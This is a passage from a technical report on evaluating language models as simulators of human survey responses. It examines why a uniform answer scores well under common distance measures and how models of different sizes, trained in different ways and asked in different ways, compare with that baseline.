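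Both readings predict that option order matters most where a model's preference is weak. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) confirm this in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* for 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. When rotating the options changed a model's choice, its two leading options usually had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities is smaller for a randomly chosen question where the choice changed than for one where it stayed the same about 85% of the time.

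A more direct test of indifference is to offer it as an answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked which of two things they preferred, and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Forced choices therefore hide a lot of neutrality, although "Depends" can also mean that the question leaves out something important.

### Missing personas, old models and written answers

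The census questions are an odd test for a model because they ask about "this person" and the prompt describes nobody. There is no right answer, so an even split is a reasonable response to the missing information. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that their results hardly changed with the eight other prompts, even the one about a US household. That prompt still doesn't single out a person, but a model could have drawn on what it knew about the country. Models also gave evenly split answers on opinion polls, where the respondent's circumstances matter less. In the questionnaire test, the prompts gradually built up a description of a person, and the records were still easy to recognise.

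None of these prompts gives the model a full persona from the start, and a persona can change the answers a great deal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports on 20 OpinionQA questions, each asked 50 times with each of five personas. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and the entropy averaged only 9% of its maximum. These answers are far from uniform, but they may still depend on option order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-3-mini, with persona prompts and found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

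It is harder to say whether these results hold for newer models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found consistent results across a wide range of sizes and training methods, but their newest models date from 2024, and the largest tuned ones showed some improvement. Nobody appears to have repeated the census test on 2026 models. In other settings, recent models have clear preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each model's choices between pairs of religions, animals, countries or policies. For seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Such models are unlikely to be indifferent on every survey question, but their preferences may not resemble those of any human population.

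The most serious objection for instruction-tuned models is that the first token may not match the answer the model would write. A tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the probabilities of the option letters then describe replies it was unlikely to give. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the written answer on 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA, each in ten random orders. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained part of the gap, since the smaller model declined about half the questions, but many mismatches remained when refusals were excluded. The prompt also easily swayed the letter. When a sample question in the prompt ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as the larger model's choice about 85% of the time, while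 the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

In five of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, written answers varied less across the ten option orders than first-token choices did. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that always declines gives the same answer in every order. But in *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage on MMLU, where refusals are rarer. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, whose first-token choices and written answers disagreed more than half the time, the written answers showed less bias towards particular letters than first-token answers already corrected with PriDe. For Mistral 7B, where the two disagreed only 10.2% of the time, the written answers had no such advantage.

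Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and reply that they set out to examine the method researchers were using, not to find the best one. That defends their criticism of first-token scores but limits what their results show about tuned models, whose written answers might have been less flat. The objection is much weaker for base models, which are not trained to open with a polite phrase or refuse. Researchers who switch to written answers still need to vary the order, because the five large models of 2024 and 2025 that replied in text or numbers changed their answers when the scale was reversed.

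## Why does a uniform answer score well?

A uniform answer doesn't indicate which option people choose most. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study that compares simulated shoppers with real ones, uses it to represent a predictor with no information about human responses, and Hu and colleagues call it the "zero-knowledge" guess. It still scores well against most populations because it lies in the middle of all possible answers and is never very far from any of them. The bounds and worked examples below are this report's own calculations from the definitions of the distances, unless a source is cited.

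### The worst case

On a scale of ordered options, the uniform answer is furthest from a population in which everyone chooses the same end. Suppose everyone picks the first of four options. The uniform answer has a quarter of its probability on each option, and those quarters have to move 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps to reach the first one. The average is 1.5 steps, half of the maximum distance of 3. With K options the average is

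(0 + 1 + … + (K − 1)) / K = (K − 1)/2,

which is again half the maximum. A population that is spread over several options can't be further away, because its distance is at most the weighted average of the distances to each of those options. The uniform answer's alignment score therefore never falls below 0.5, whatever people think. A model that puts all its probability on the wrong end of the scale can score 0.

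An answer doesn't have to be flat to have this guarantee, only centred. If μ is an answer's average position on the scale, its lowest possible score is

1 − max(μ − 1, K − μ) / (K − 1),

which is 0.5 if μ is the exact midpoint and lower otherwise. Always choosing the middle of a five-point scale is thus as safe in the worst case as a uniform answer. The two differ against other populations, though. If half the people choose each end of the scale, the uniform answer scores 0.80 and the middle answer only 0.50.

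Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, give a real example of an answer near the middle. They prompted Bielik, a Polish model, to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked how important God was in his life on a scale from 1 to 10. The model answered 5 about 90% of the time. Among real men in this group, the most common answer was 10, which 37% chose. Even so, the normalised Wasserstein distance was only 0.365, which gives an alignment score of 0.635.

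Total variation does not make the middle options safer in this way. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* points out that it is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which all options are equally far apart. The uniform answer's worst case is that everyone chooses the same option. It puts 1/K of its probability on that option, so its distance is 1 − 1/K. No other answer has a smaller worst-case distance, because any other answer gives some option less than 1/K, and everyone might choose that option.

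With four options, the average of the uniform answer and a unanimous population is (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). The Kullback-Leibler divergence to this average is 0.678 bits from the unanimous population and 0.420 bits from the uniform answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is half their sum, 0.549 bits out of a possible 1.

The table shows the lowest score that a uniform answer can get, with each distance converted to a score in the usual way.

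| Distance | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Real populations are rarely unanimous, so a uniform answer usually scores well above these minimums. If every possible division of people over four ordered options were equally likely, a uniform answer would have an average alignment score of 0.83. A guess drawn at random from the same divisions would average 0.77. A score of about 0.8 on this scale is therefore weak evidence that a model contains any information about the population.

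da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, found high scores of this sort alongside very little knowledge of how groups differ. They compared models with demographic groups in the World Values Survey, using 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting an answer. The median accuracy, which they calculate in the same way as the alignment score, was about 0.83. They also measured whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers. On that measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the median was about 0.06.

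### Why guessing is worse than staying flat

Convexity, rather than a low worst-case risk, explains why a uniform answer often beats answers that take a position. A distance is convex in the model's answer if the distance from the people's answers to the average of several model answers is never greater than the average of the separate distances.

Total variation is convex because errors in opposite directions cancel when answers are averaged. Suppose 30% of people choose an option, and a model gives it a probability of 0.5 once and 0.1 another time. Each answer is off by 0.2, but their average is right. The same reasoning applies to the cumulative shares in the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is.

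Now take any fixed answer p and assign its shares to the options at random. Over all possible orders, each option receives each share equally often, so the average of the reordered answers is the uniform answer u. Convexity then gives

D(u, q) ≤ average of D(reordered p, q),

where D is the distance and q is the people's answer distribution. A uniform answer therefore does at least as well as the average result of guessing which option gets which share.

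People's answers to the earlier military question were split (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). Suppose a model knows these four shares exactly but not which options they belong to. If it assigns them at random, its average total variation distance is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the uniform answer. Its average alignment score is 0.83, the same as the uniform answer's. Knowing how divided people are is therefore no advantage here without some idea of which options they prefer. A more confident model that assigns shares of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 at random does much worse, with an average total variation distance of 0.56 and an average alignment score of 0.69.

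The averaging argument fails for the Jensen-Shannon distance, because the distance is the square root of the divergence and taking the square root does not preserve convexity. Suppose everyone chooses the first of two options. The uniform answer's distance is 0.558. A model that puts all its probability on one option, chosen at random, has a distance of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average is 0.5, which is better than the uniform answer's distance. With the divergence, the uniform answer is better, at 0.311 compared with an average of 0.5 for the guessing model. Durmus and colleagues used the distance for GlobalOpinionQA, so the averaging argument doesn't automatically apply to their scores, though the worst-case limits do.

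Convexity also affects the adjusted response, which is the average of a model's answers over many option orders. The adjusted response scores at least as high as the separate orders do on average. This is true for every convex distance and every model, including one that chooses answers only by their letter labels.

### Three answers to the same question

An answer that ranks the options correctly can still score worse than a uniform one. The table compares three answers to the military question. The first is uniform, the second ranks the options correctly but is much too confident, and the third is nearly flat and reverses the ranking, apart from a tie in the middle. Lower values are better for total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and higher values are better for the alignment score.

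| Answer | Shares | Total variation | Alignment score | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.040 |
| Sharp, right ranking | 0.80, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.753 | 0.140 |
| Flat, reversed ranking | 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.783 | 0.066 |

The alignment score compares cumulative shares, which are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for the people, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 for the sharp answer, and 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70 for the reversed answer. The absolute differences from the people's shares add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.74 for the sharp answer and 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.65 for the reversed answer. Dividing each distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the scores in the table.

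The uniform answer ranks first on all three measures and the reversed answer second. Yet the reversed answer gives its largest share to "No confidence at all", the option the fewest people chose, while the sharp answer gives its largest share to the most popular one.

Whether this ranking is reasonable depends on how the answer will be used. The reversed answer is more useful for estimating how many people have a great deal of confidence in the military, because the true figure is 40% and the reversed answer gives 20%, while the sharp answer gives 80%. The sharp answer is better for finding out which view is most common. The scores are therefore a fair measure of error in the percentages but a poor measure of whether a model can identify the most common view.

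The sharp answer would do better against the uniform answer if it were less extreme or if people were less divided. The model in the first section gave a less extreme answer, (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10), which ties with the uniform answer on total variation but has a higher alignment score, 0.90 compared with 0.83. The uniform answer does well only where people are fairly divided. If people had answered (0.85, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01), the sharp answer would score 0.98, the uniform answer 0.57 and the reversed answer 0.52.

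Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, report a similar reversal in real data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 1,000 people with different personas and compared the totals with human surveys. On whether the country spends too much, too little or the right amount on the problems of big cities, about 58% of people chose the most popular option, as did 98% of the simulated people. The simulation also had the other two options in the right order. On whether respondents limit how much sugar they eat, 57% of people chose the first of two options but only 34% of the simulated people did, so the simulation had the majority wrong.

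The sugar question still scored better. Its total variation distance was 0.23, against 0.41 for the question about cities, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.03, against 0.14. The Wasserstein distances convert to alignment scores of 0.77 for sugar and 0.72 for cities. This comparison is less controlled than the invented one because the questions are different and have different numbers of options. But on the question about cities, a uniform answer would have scored better than the correctly ranked simulation on both total variation distance (0.25) and alignment (0.79).

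### Do some measures reward flatness more than others?

A uniform answer benefits from being in the middle under every measure so far. Some measures also give a better score to the flatter of two answers with errors of the same size. Machete (2011) proved this for log loss, a common way to score forecasts, in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. For a survey, one can average it over respondents, using the probability that the model gave to each person's choice. A uniform answer over four options always has a log loss of 2 bits per person. On the military question, the sharp answer averages 2.54 bits and the reversed one 2.10. The true distribution would average 1.85, the lowest possible. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the people to the model, which is 0.15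 for the uniform answer, 0.70 for the sharp one and 0.26 for the reversed one. From the model to the people, the figures are 0.18, 0.52 and 0.29. Both directions rank the answers in the same order as before, but the sharp answer is further behind the other two when the divergence is measured from the people to the model.

Machete compared forecasts that err by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose 70% of people choose "Yes". A model that predicts 50%, which is a uniform answer, and a model that predicts 90% are both off by 20 points. The table shows how some common measures score them.

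| Measure | Model says 50% | Model says 90% | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.200 | tie |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.080 | 0.080 | tie |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.030 | 0.047 | 50% |
| Kullback-Leibler, people to model | 0.119 | 0.222 | 50% |
| Kullback-Leibler, model to people | 0.126 | 0.168 | 50% |

On a two-option question, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, so it also gives the same score to two equal errors, one flatter and one overconfident. Machete shows that the Brier score, a standard forecast measure based on squared errors, scores them equally too. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and both directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence favor the flatter error. Log loss favors it most strongly here, giving the overconfident model almost twice the penalty.

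Machete also found that the spherical score does the opposite and gives a better result to the sharper of two forecasts with equal errors. It treats a forecast as an arrow in space and divides the probability of the chosen option by the arrow's length. In the example above, the model that gives 90% therefore scores better. On the military question, though, the sharp answer still scores worse than the reversed one, because its error is too large for this mild preference to offset. Its cosine with the people's answer is 0.838, against 0.850 for the reversed answer, where 1 means the same direction.

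The Kullback-Leibler divergence can also be infinite, and which answers this affects depends on the direction in which it is computed. From people to model, it is always finite for a uniform answer, which gives no option zero probability. But it is infinite for an otherwise excellent model that gives zero probability to a rare option that some people chose. Meister and colleagues chose total variation partly to avoid this, since sequences of letters and verbalised distributions often contain zeros. In their example, two distributions are almost identical, with 5% on the last option in the first and none in the second. The total variation distance between them is 0.05, but the divergence from the first to the second is infinite.

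Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured divergence from model to people, which can penalize the uniform answer instead. If nobody chose one of the options, the uniform answer's divergence is infinite because it gives that option some probability. If people answer (0.90, 0.10, 0, 0), for example, a model that puts all its probability on the first option has a divergence of only 0.15 bits, while the uniform answer's is infinite. In this direction, uniform answers therefore score well when people are fairly evenly divided but can score very badly when people nearly agree.

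A harsher measure can lower every score without changing the order. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in a security survey. The models looked close to the experts by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most looked far from them on a score based on chi-square, which divides each squared error by the expected share. On the military question, chi-square with the human shares as the expected ones still puts both flat answers, the uniform one (0.30) and the reversed one (0.52), closer to the human answers than the sharp one (0.68).

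The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives little weight to small errors, which makes the gap between the two measures in the security survey less surprising. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves bounds which imply that the divergence, measured in bits, is never larger than the total variation distance. It is often much smaller, as the table of three answers shows. Subtracting the divergence from 1 would give the uniform answer a score of 0.96 and the sharp answer 0.86, although the sharp answer has 40% of its probability in the wrong place.

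### The true distribution still scores best

All these distances are zero only when the model's distribution equals the people's. A uniform answer therefore can't beat a model that reproduces the population exactly, and can match it only if the people's answers are also uniform. The corresponding property in forecasting is called strict propriety, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest only for the true probabilities. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't improve the expected score by moving the forecast towards 50%.

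But this property determines only which forecast scores best. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper measures can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, and that the choice of measure should depend on the application. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) makes the same point starting from a practical problem, and argues that one has to decide which type of imperfect forecast is preferable. Language models are imperfect forecasters of survey answers, so the choice of measure can affect how alignment scores rank them.

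A nearly uniform answer is also reasonable when a model has no information about which option is popular. It accurately expresses the uncertainty, and a measure that rewarded a bold guess instead would encourage false confidence. But the resulting score can mislead when someone treats it as evidence that the model reflects a population's views. A model that flattened its answer because it was uncertain gets the same score as one that has partial knowledge and is wrong by the same amount.

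*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) shows that the Wasserstein distance between two finite samples is on average above zero even if both come from the same population, because chance differences in either direction add to the distance instead of cancelling out. Noise therefore worsens the score of a model that answers by repeated sampling, while a uniform answer read from first-token probabilities has no sampling noise of its own.

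With few draws, sampling error can eliminate a perfect model's advantage over the uniform answer. Suppose a model's probabilities exactly match the people's on the military question, and a researcher estimates them from ten draws, as Merzlyakova and colleagues did for each question in each format. The average total variation distance would be 0.199, almost the same as the uniform answer's 0.200. The perfect model would still lead on the alignment score, but only by 0.90 to 0.83.

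## Do current models beat a uniform answer?

Whether a language model beats a uniform answer depends heavily on how researchers elicit its answer. Large models usually do better than uniform when they write out an estimated percentage for each answer option. Tuned models often do worse than uniform when researchers read their first-token probabilities or ask them to answer as one person at a time.

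### One model, two results

Meister and colleagues scored a uniform answer on the same questions as their five models. Its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.363. The table shows the models' results, and lower values are better.

| Model | First-token probabilities | 30 letters in a row | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
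| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Uniform answer | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

All three sets of first-token probabilities did worse than the uniform answer, and the other ten results all did better. GPT-4 had the largest error in the table with one method and nearly the smallest with another.

Concentrated probability explains much of the first-token error. If a model puts all its probability on one option, its total variation distance is the share of people who chose something else. If GPT-4 did this on every question, its error of 0.550 would mean that an average of 45% of people chose the same option as the model. Such a model would be fairly good at picking a popular option but would estimate the percentages poorly.

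The models also had information that a uniform answer doesn't use. The averages combine two kinds of prompt, one of which included the group's real answers to five similar questions. The results therefore partly measure how well a model can adapt survey data in its prompt.

Meister and colleagues also report a baseline that puts all the probability on the most popular option, with an error of 0.712. This is hard to reconcile with their uniform baseline. An error of 0.712 would mean that the most popular option attracted only 29% of people on average. On a four-option question, a population that evenly divided could be at most about 0.12 from uniform. The uniform figure is probably the correct one, because it is close to the 0.348 that Hu and colleagues found on a much larger set of questions.

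Crowd workers who estimated how a group would answer had an average error of 0.250 on the US opinion and book questions, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalised distributions. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to predict the other political party's opinions poorly and nobody would base a survey on their guesses.

### Results across 45 models

On SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, a uniform answer scores 0 and a perfect match with the human answers scores 100. Its 20 datasets include opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.191, a little over half the uniform answer's.

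Most models did much worse. Thirty-four of them scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than assuming an even split across the answers. All ten had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Scores rose with model size in nearly every family, but reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason first.

The best model's score of 40.80 can't show that its answers are closer to uniform than to the human answers, which is how Hu and colleagues interpret it. The score compares the model's distance from the human answers with the uniform answer's distance from them. It doesn't measure the distance between the model's answers and the uniform answer, so a model could score 40 with answers that are much too concentrated.

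Results also varied by subject. The best models scored about 60 on OpinionQA, but even they often did worse than a uniform answer on Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and how funny people find a joke. Hu and colleagues suggest that training a model to be agreeable and harmless makes it worse at imitating people who aren't. That might explain the results on Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, but probably not the results on jokes.

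Base models come closest to the early finding of near-uniform answers. The best of them, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.90, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.21, where a uniform answer scores 0. A score near 0 can also come from confident answers that are wrong about as often as they are right. But the base models' errors were smaller on questions that divided people, as expected if their answers were fairly uniform.

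### Instruction tuning and disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers. On questions where people largely agreed, the tuned versions scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank steadily as people became more divided and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models scored higher. The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942.

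Their explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Training on text heavily penalises a base model for giving a low probability to something people write, so it learns to spread its probability widely. Later training rewards responses that raters prefer, and a model can do well by always giving the same good response. Concentrating on one answer helps a model match a survey when 90% of people agree, but makes the match worse when they split four ways.

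The correlation is strong partly because it comes from averages over groups of questions, which hide most of the variation between individual questions. A regression on individual questions that also included the model and dataset explained only 17% of the variation in error. The relationship therefore describes the overall trend well but is a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular question.

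A mediation analysis then split the overall effect of tuning into a part that works through the spread of the model's answers and a part that doesn't. It used two regressions:

1. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of a model's answers by 0.11, after accounting for the dataset, the model family and how divided people were.
2. With tuning held constant, each unit of entropy was worth 15.60 points. The loss of spread therefore cost about 0.11 × 15.60 points, or 1.74 before rounding.

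In the second regression, tuned models also gained 6.46 points that the change in entropy didn't account for, so their net gain was 6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to tuned models being better at following instructions and taking on a persona.

The design can't separate that ability from the way the models answered, because only the tuned models wrote out percentages. The answering method strongly affects the scores. Several tuned models scored far below 0 when Hu and colleagues read their first-token probabilities instead. The 4.72-point gain is therefore the combined effect of tuning a model and asking it for percentages. Tuning alone, with first-token probabilities used throughout, would have made these models worse.

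Opinion surveys are close to the point where the advantage disappears. Human answers have an average entropy of about 0.75 on the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, so a benchmark could favour base models if people disagreed slightly more on its questions, or tuned models if they disagreed slightly less.

Some further training seems to preserve the spread of answers. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for the ordinary tuned version. Centaur scored highest on questions that divided people, while the ordinary version scored highest on questions where they agreed.

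### Estimating a group or answering as a person

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of open base and tuned models on two tasks. Both tasks used the same 59 four-option questions about economic issues, taken from a 2019 Pew survey, and covered the US public and six groups within it, such as Democrats and Protestants.

In the first task, estimation, a model wrote the percentages it expected. In the second, emulation, it answered as if it were a person. A base model continued an interview transcript, and a tuned model followed an instruction to play a participant. Each model wrote 100 replies per question without seeing the answer options, so their order and labels couldn't influence the replies. Another language model then sorted the replies into those options. The sorting added some error, since the sorting model agreed with a human on only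 74% of a sample of 200 replies.

The table shows average errors over the seven populations. TV is total variation, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which can be at most 3 here.

| Model | Training | Estimation, TV | Estimation, W | Emulation, TV | Emulation, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B | tuned | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
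| Olmo 3 7B | tuned | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | tuned | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | tuned | 0.142 | 0.267 | – | – |
| Uniform answer | none | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the uniform answer's error when it estimated percentages, with an alignment score of 0.91 against 0.81. The smaller models did less well, and both versions of Olmo 3 7B were slightly worse than the uniform answer at estimation.

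At emulation, every tuned model had a larger total variation distance than the uniform answer. Their replies were too alike. Grief-Albert and colleagues had set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety, but the tuned models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies, measured by shared two-word phrases.

Across three models and seven populations, the base models beat the uniform answer at emulation in 20 of 21 comparisons on the Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on total variation. The two can disagree because the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the misplaced probability is from the right option. Suppose people answer (0.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10) and a model answers (0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10). The model's total variation distance is 0.30, the same as the uniform answer's. But its misplaced probability is on the third option instead of the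 second, only one step away, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.30 while the uniform answer's is 0.40. The base models apparently made many errors of this kind.

The ten losses on total variation also follow a political pattern. All three base models beat the uniform answer for Democrats and the very liberal but lost to it for Republicans and the very conservative. The models' errors were 0.03 to 0.04 higher for Republicans than for Democrats, while the uniform answer's error was lower by about twice that amount (0.250 for Republicans and 0.325 for Democrats). Much of the pattern therefore comes from Republicans' responses being spread more evenly across the answer options.

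A model that scores worse than the uniform answer can still reflect differences between groups, which a uniform answer cannot do because it is the same for everybody. The base models' answers differed most between roughly the same pairs of groups as people's answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75.

Other studies also find that tuned models match human answers better when they estimate the distribution than when they answer as individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers to the US General Social Survey was 0.011 to 0.023 when models estimated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same for most general-purpose models on behavioural science tasks, but not for models trained on human behaviour. One of these, Centaur, came second among the models whose answers the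 researchers sampled but last among those that described the distribution in words.

Newer commercial models also do poorly at reproducing a population's answers by predicting one person at a time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a test in which three models predicted individual people's answers about vaccine safety. A quarter of the real respondents chose the neutral option, but GPT-5.4-mini assigned it to nobody, Gemini 3 Flash to 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5%. The study doesn't report a uniform baseline, but the error on the neutral option alone puts each model's total variation distance from the real answers at 0.2 or more.

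### The models of late 2026

The newest models beat a uniform answer by a wide margin. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 961 older questions, nearly all from SimBench's datasets. It measured each model by how many randomly chosen people it would take to give equally accurate answers.

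The conversion uses the sum of squared errors over the options. If a share θₖ of the population chooses option k, a random sample of r people has an expected squared error of V/r, where

V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ).

A model with an average squared error of G is therefore worth r = V/G respondents, where V is also averaged over the questions. On the earlier question about confidence in the military, where people's answers were (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), V is 0.70 and the uniform answer's squared error is 0.05. A uniform answer is worth 0.70/0.05 = 14 respondents on that question, because people are so divided that a poll that small would have the same average squared error.

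On the 961 questions, a uniform answer was worth 4.4 respondents. Every model did better, ranging from 6.2 for OLMo 3 7B to 23.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. Worth is inversely proportional to squared error, so the best model's squared error was about 19% of the uniform answer's, and its typical error (the square root) was about 44% of the uniform answer's.

These surveys were public before the companies trained the models, so the models may have memorised some of the results. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, far more than on any other survey, which makes some memorisation likely. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls that began in October or November 2026, after every model's training. On these, a uniform answer was worth 5.4 respondents and the models ranged from 6.8 to 49.1, in almost the same order as before, so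 memory alone doesn't explain their lead over a uniform answer. The best models had higher values on the new polls than on the old ones, but memory may still have helped on the old ones, because most of the new questions came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

Regional differences are large. The table compares the best and weakest models with a uniform answer on four of the older surveys, in respondents.

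| Survey | Uniform answer | OLMo 3 7B | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (United States) | 3.0 | 8 | 79 |
| European Social Survey | 7.3 | 9 | 45 |
| Afrobarometer | 3.5 | 5 | 17 |
| Latinobarómetro | 5.5 | 5 | 17 |

OLMo 3 7B failed to beat the uniform answer on the Latin American survey. Even Claude Fable 5.2 had about a third of the uniform answer's squared error there, compared with 4% on OpinionQA. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's total error, so a model that beats the uniform answer by a wide margin on average may still do badly on a particular question.

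Beating a uniform answer is also a modest achievement. Bang and colleagues tried two other baselines that need no model. The average human answer to other questions with the same options was worth 8.1 respondents, and another population's real answer to the same question was worth 9.8. Both beat all five open models in the study, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Ahnert and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the real answers shuffled among the respondents. It matches the overall distribution exactly but contains no information about who gave which answer.

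How new models are asked still affects their scores. Three small open models, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, had trouble writing sensible percentages, so Bang and colleagues read their first-token probabilities and averaged them over the original and reversed option orders. Before any statistical correction, the models were worth 1.8, 3.9 and 1.3 respondents, all below the uniform answer's 4.4. They passed it only after a correction that made their answers less extreme and gave more weight to options such as "don't know". When Qwen3.5 9B did write percentages, it was worth 5.7 respondents without any correction.

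### Too concentrated or too flat

Uniform answers first drew attention because models' adjusted responses resembled them more than they resembled the answers of any human population. When researchers use first-token probabilities, tuned models now tend to have the opposite problem, and their answers are less spread out than people's. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured the spread of answers from six tuned models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when the models answered as members of a group. Across the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the average normalised entropy was 0.32 for first-token probabilities, 0.85 for verbalised distributions and 0.75 for people.

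The first-token average ranged from about 0.09 for GPT-4.1, which put almost all its probability on one option, to about 0.50 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With this method, all six models gave more concentrated answer distributions than people did, but their distributions were slightly flatter than people's when they wrote percentages.

Part of the contrast with the early finding comes from how the studies handled option order. Liu and colleagues used a single order instead of averaging over many, so a model that merely chooses by letter looks concentrated rather than flat in their results. But choosing by letter can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested were too uniform in their wording and too concentrated in their opinions even though they never saw the options. The three small models that Bang and colleagues tested also remained overconfident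 after averaging over two orders, although two orders cancel only some of the bias on a question with more than two options.

Near-uniform answers are therefore mainly a feature of base models and of answers averaged over option orders. Verbalised distributions also tend towards uniform, but less strongly, and they still contain real information. On the World Values Survey, a uniform answer has an alignment score of 0.800 with the United States. The verbalised distributions of three large open models scored between 0.892 and 0.906, even though the prompt didn't mention a country.

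Much of the advantage of verbalised distributions over first-token probabilities comes from their spread, which is closer to that of people's answers. Liu and colleagues also measured how close each method's most likely option was to the one that most people chose, with partial credit for near misses on the scale. Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher on this test with first-token probabilities (0.813) than with verbalised distributions (0.791). But its average alignment score over 66 countries and regions was lower with first-token probabilities (0.804) than with verbalised distributions (0.865).

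## Why do models seem to agree most with groups whose opinions are evenly split?

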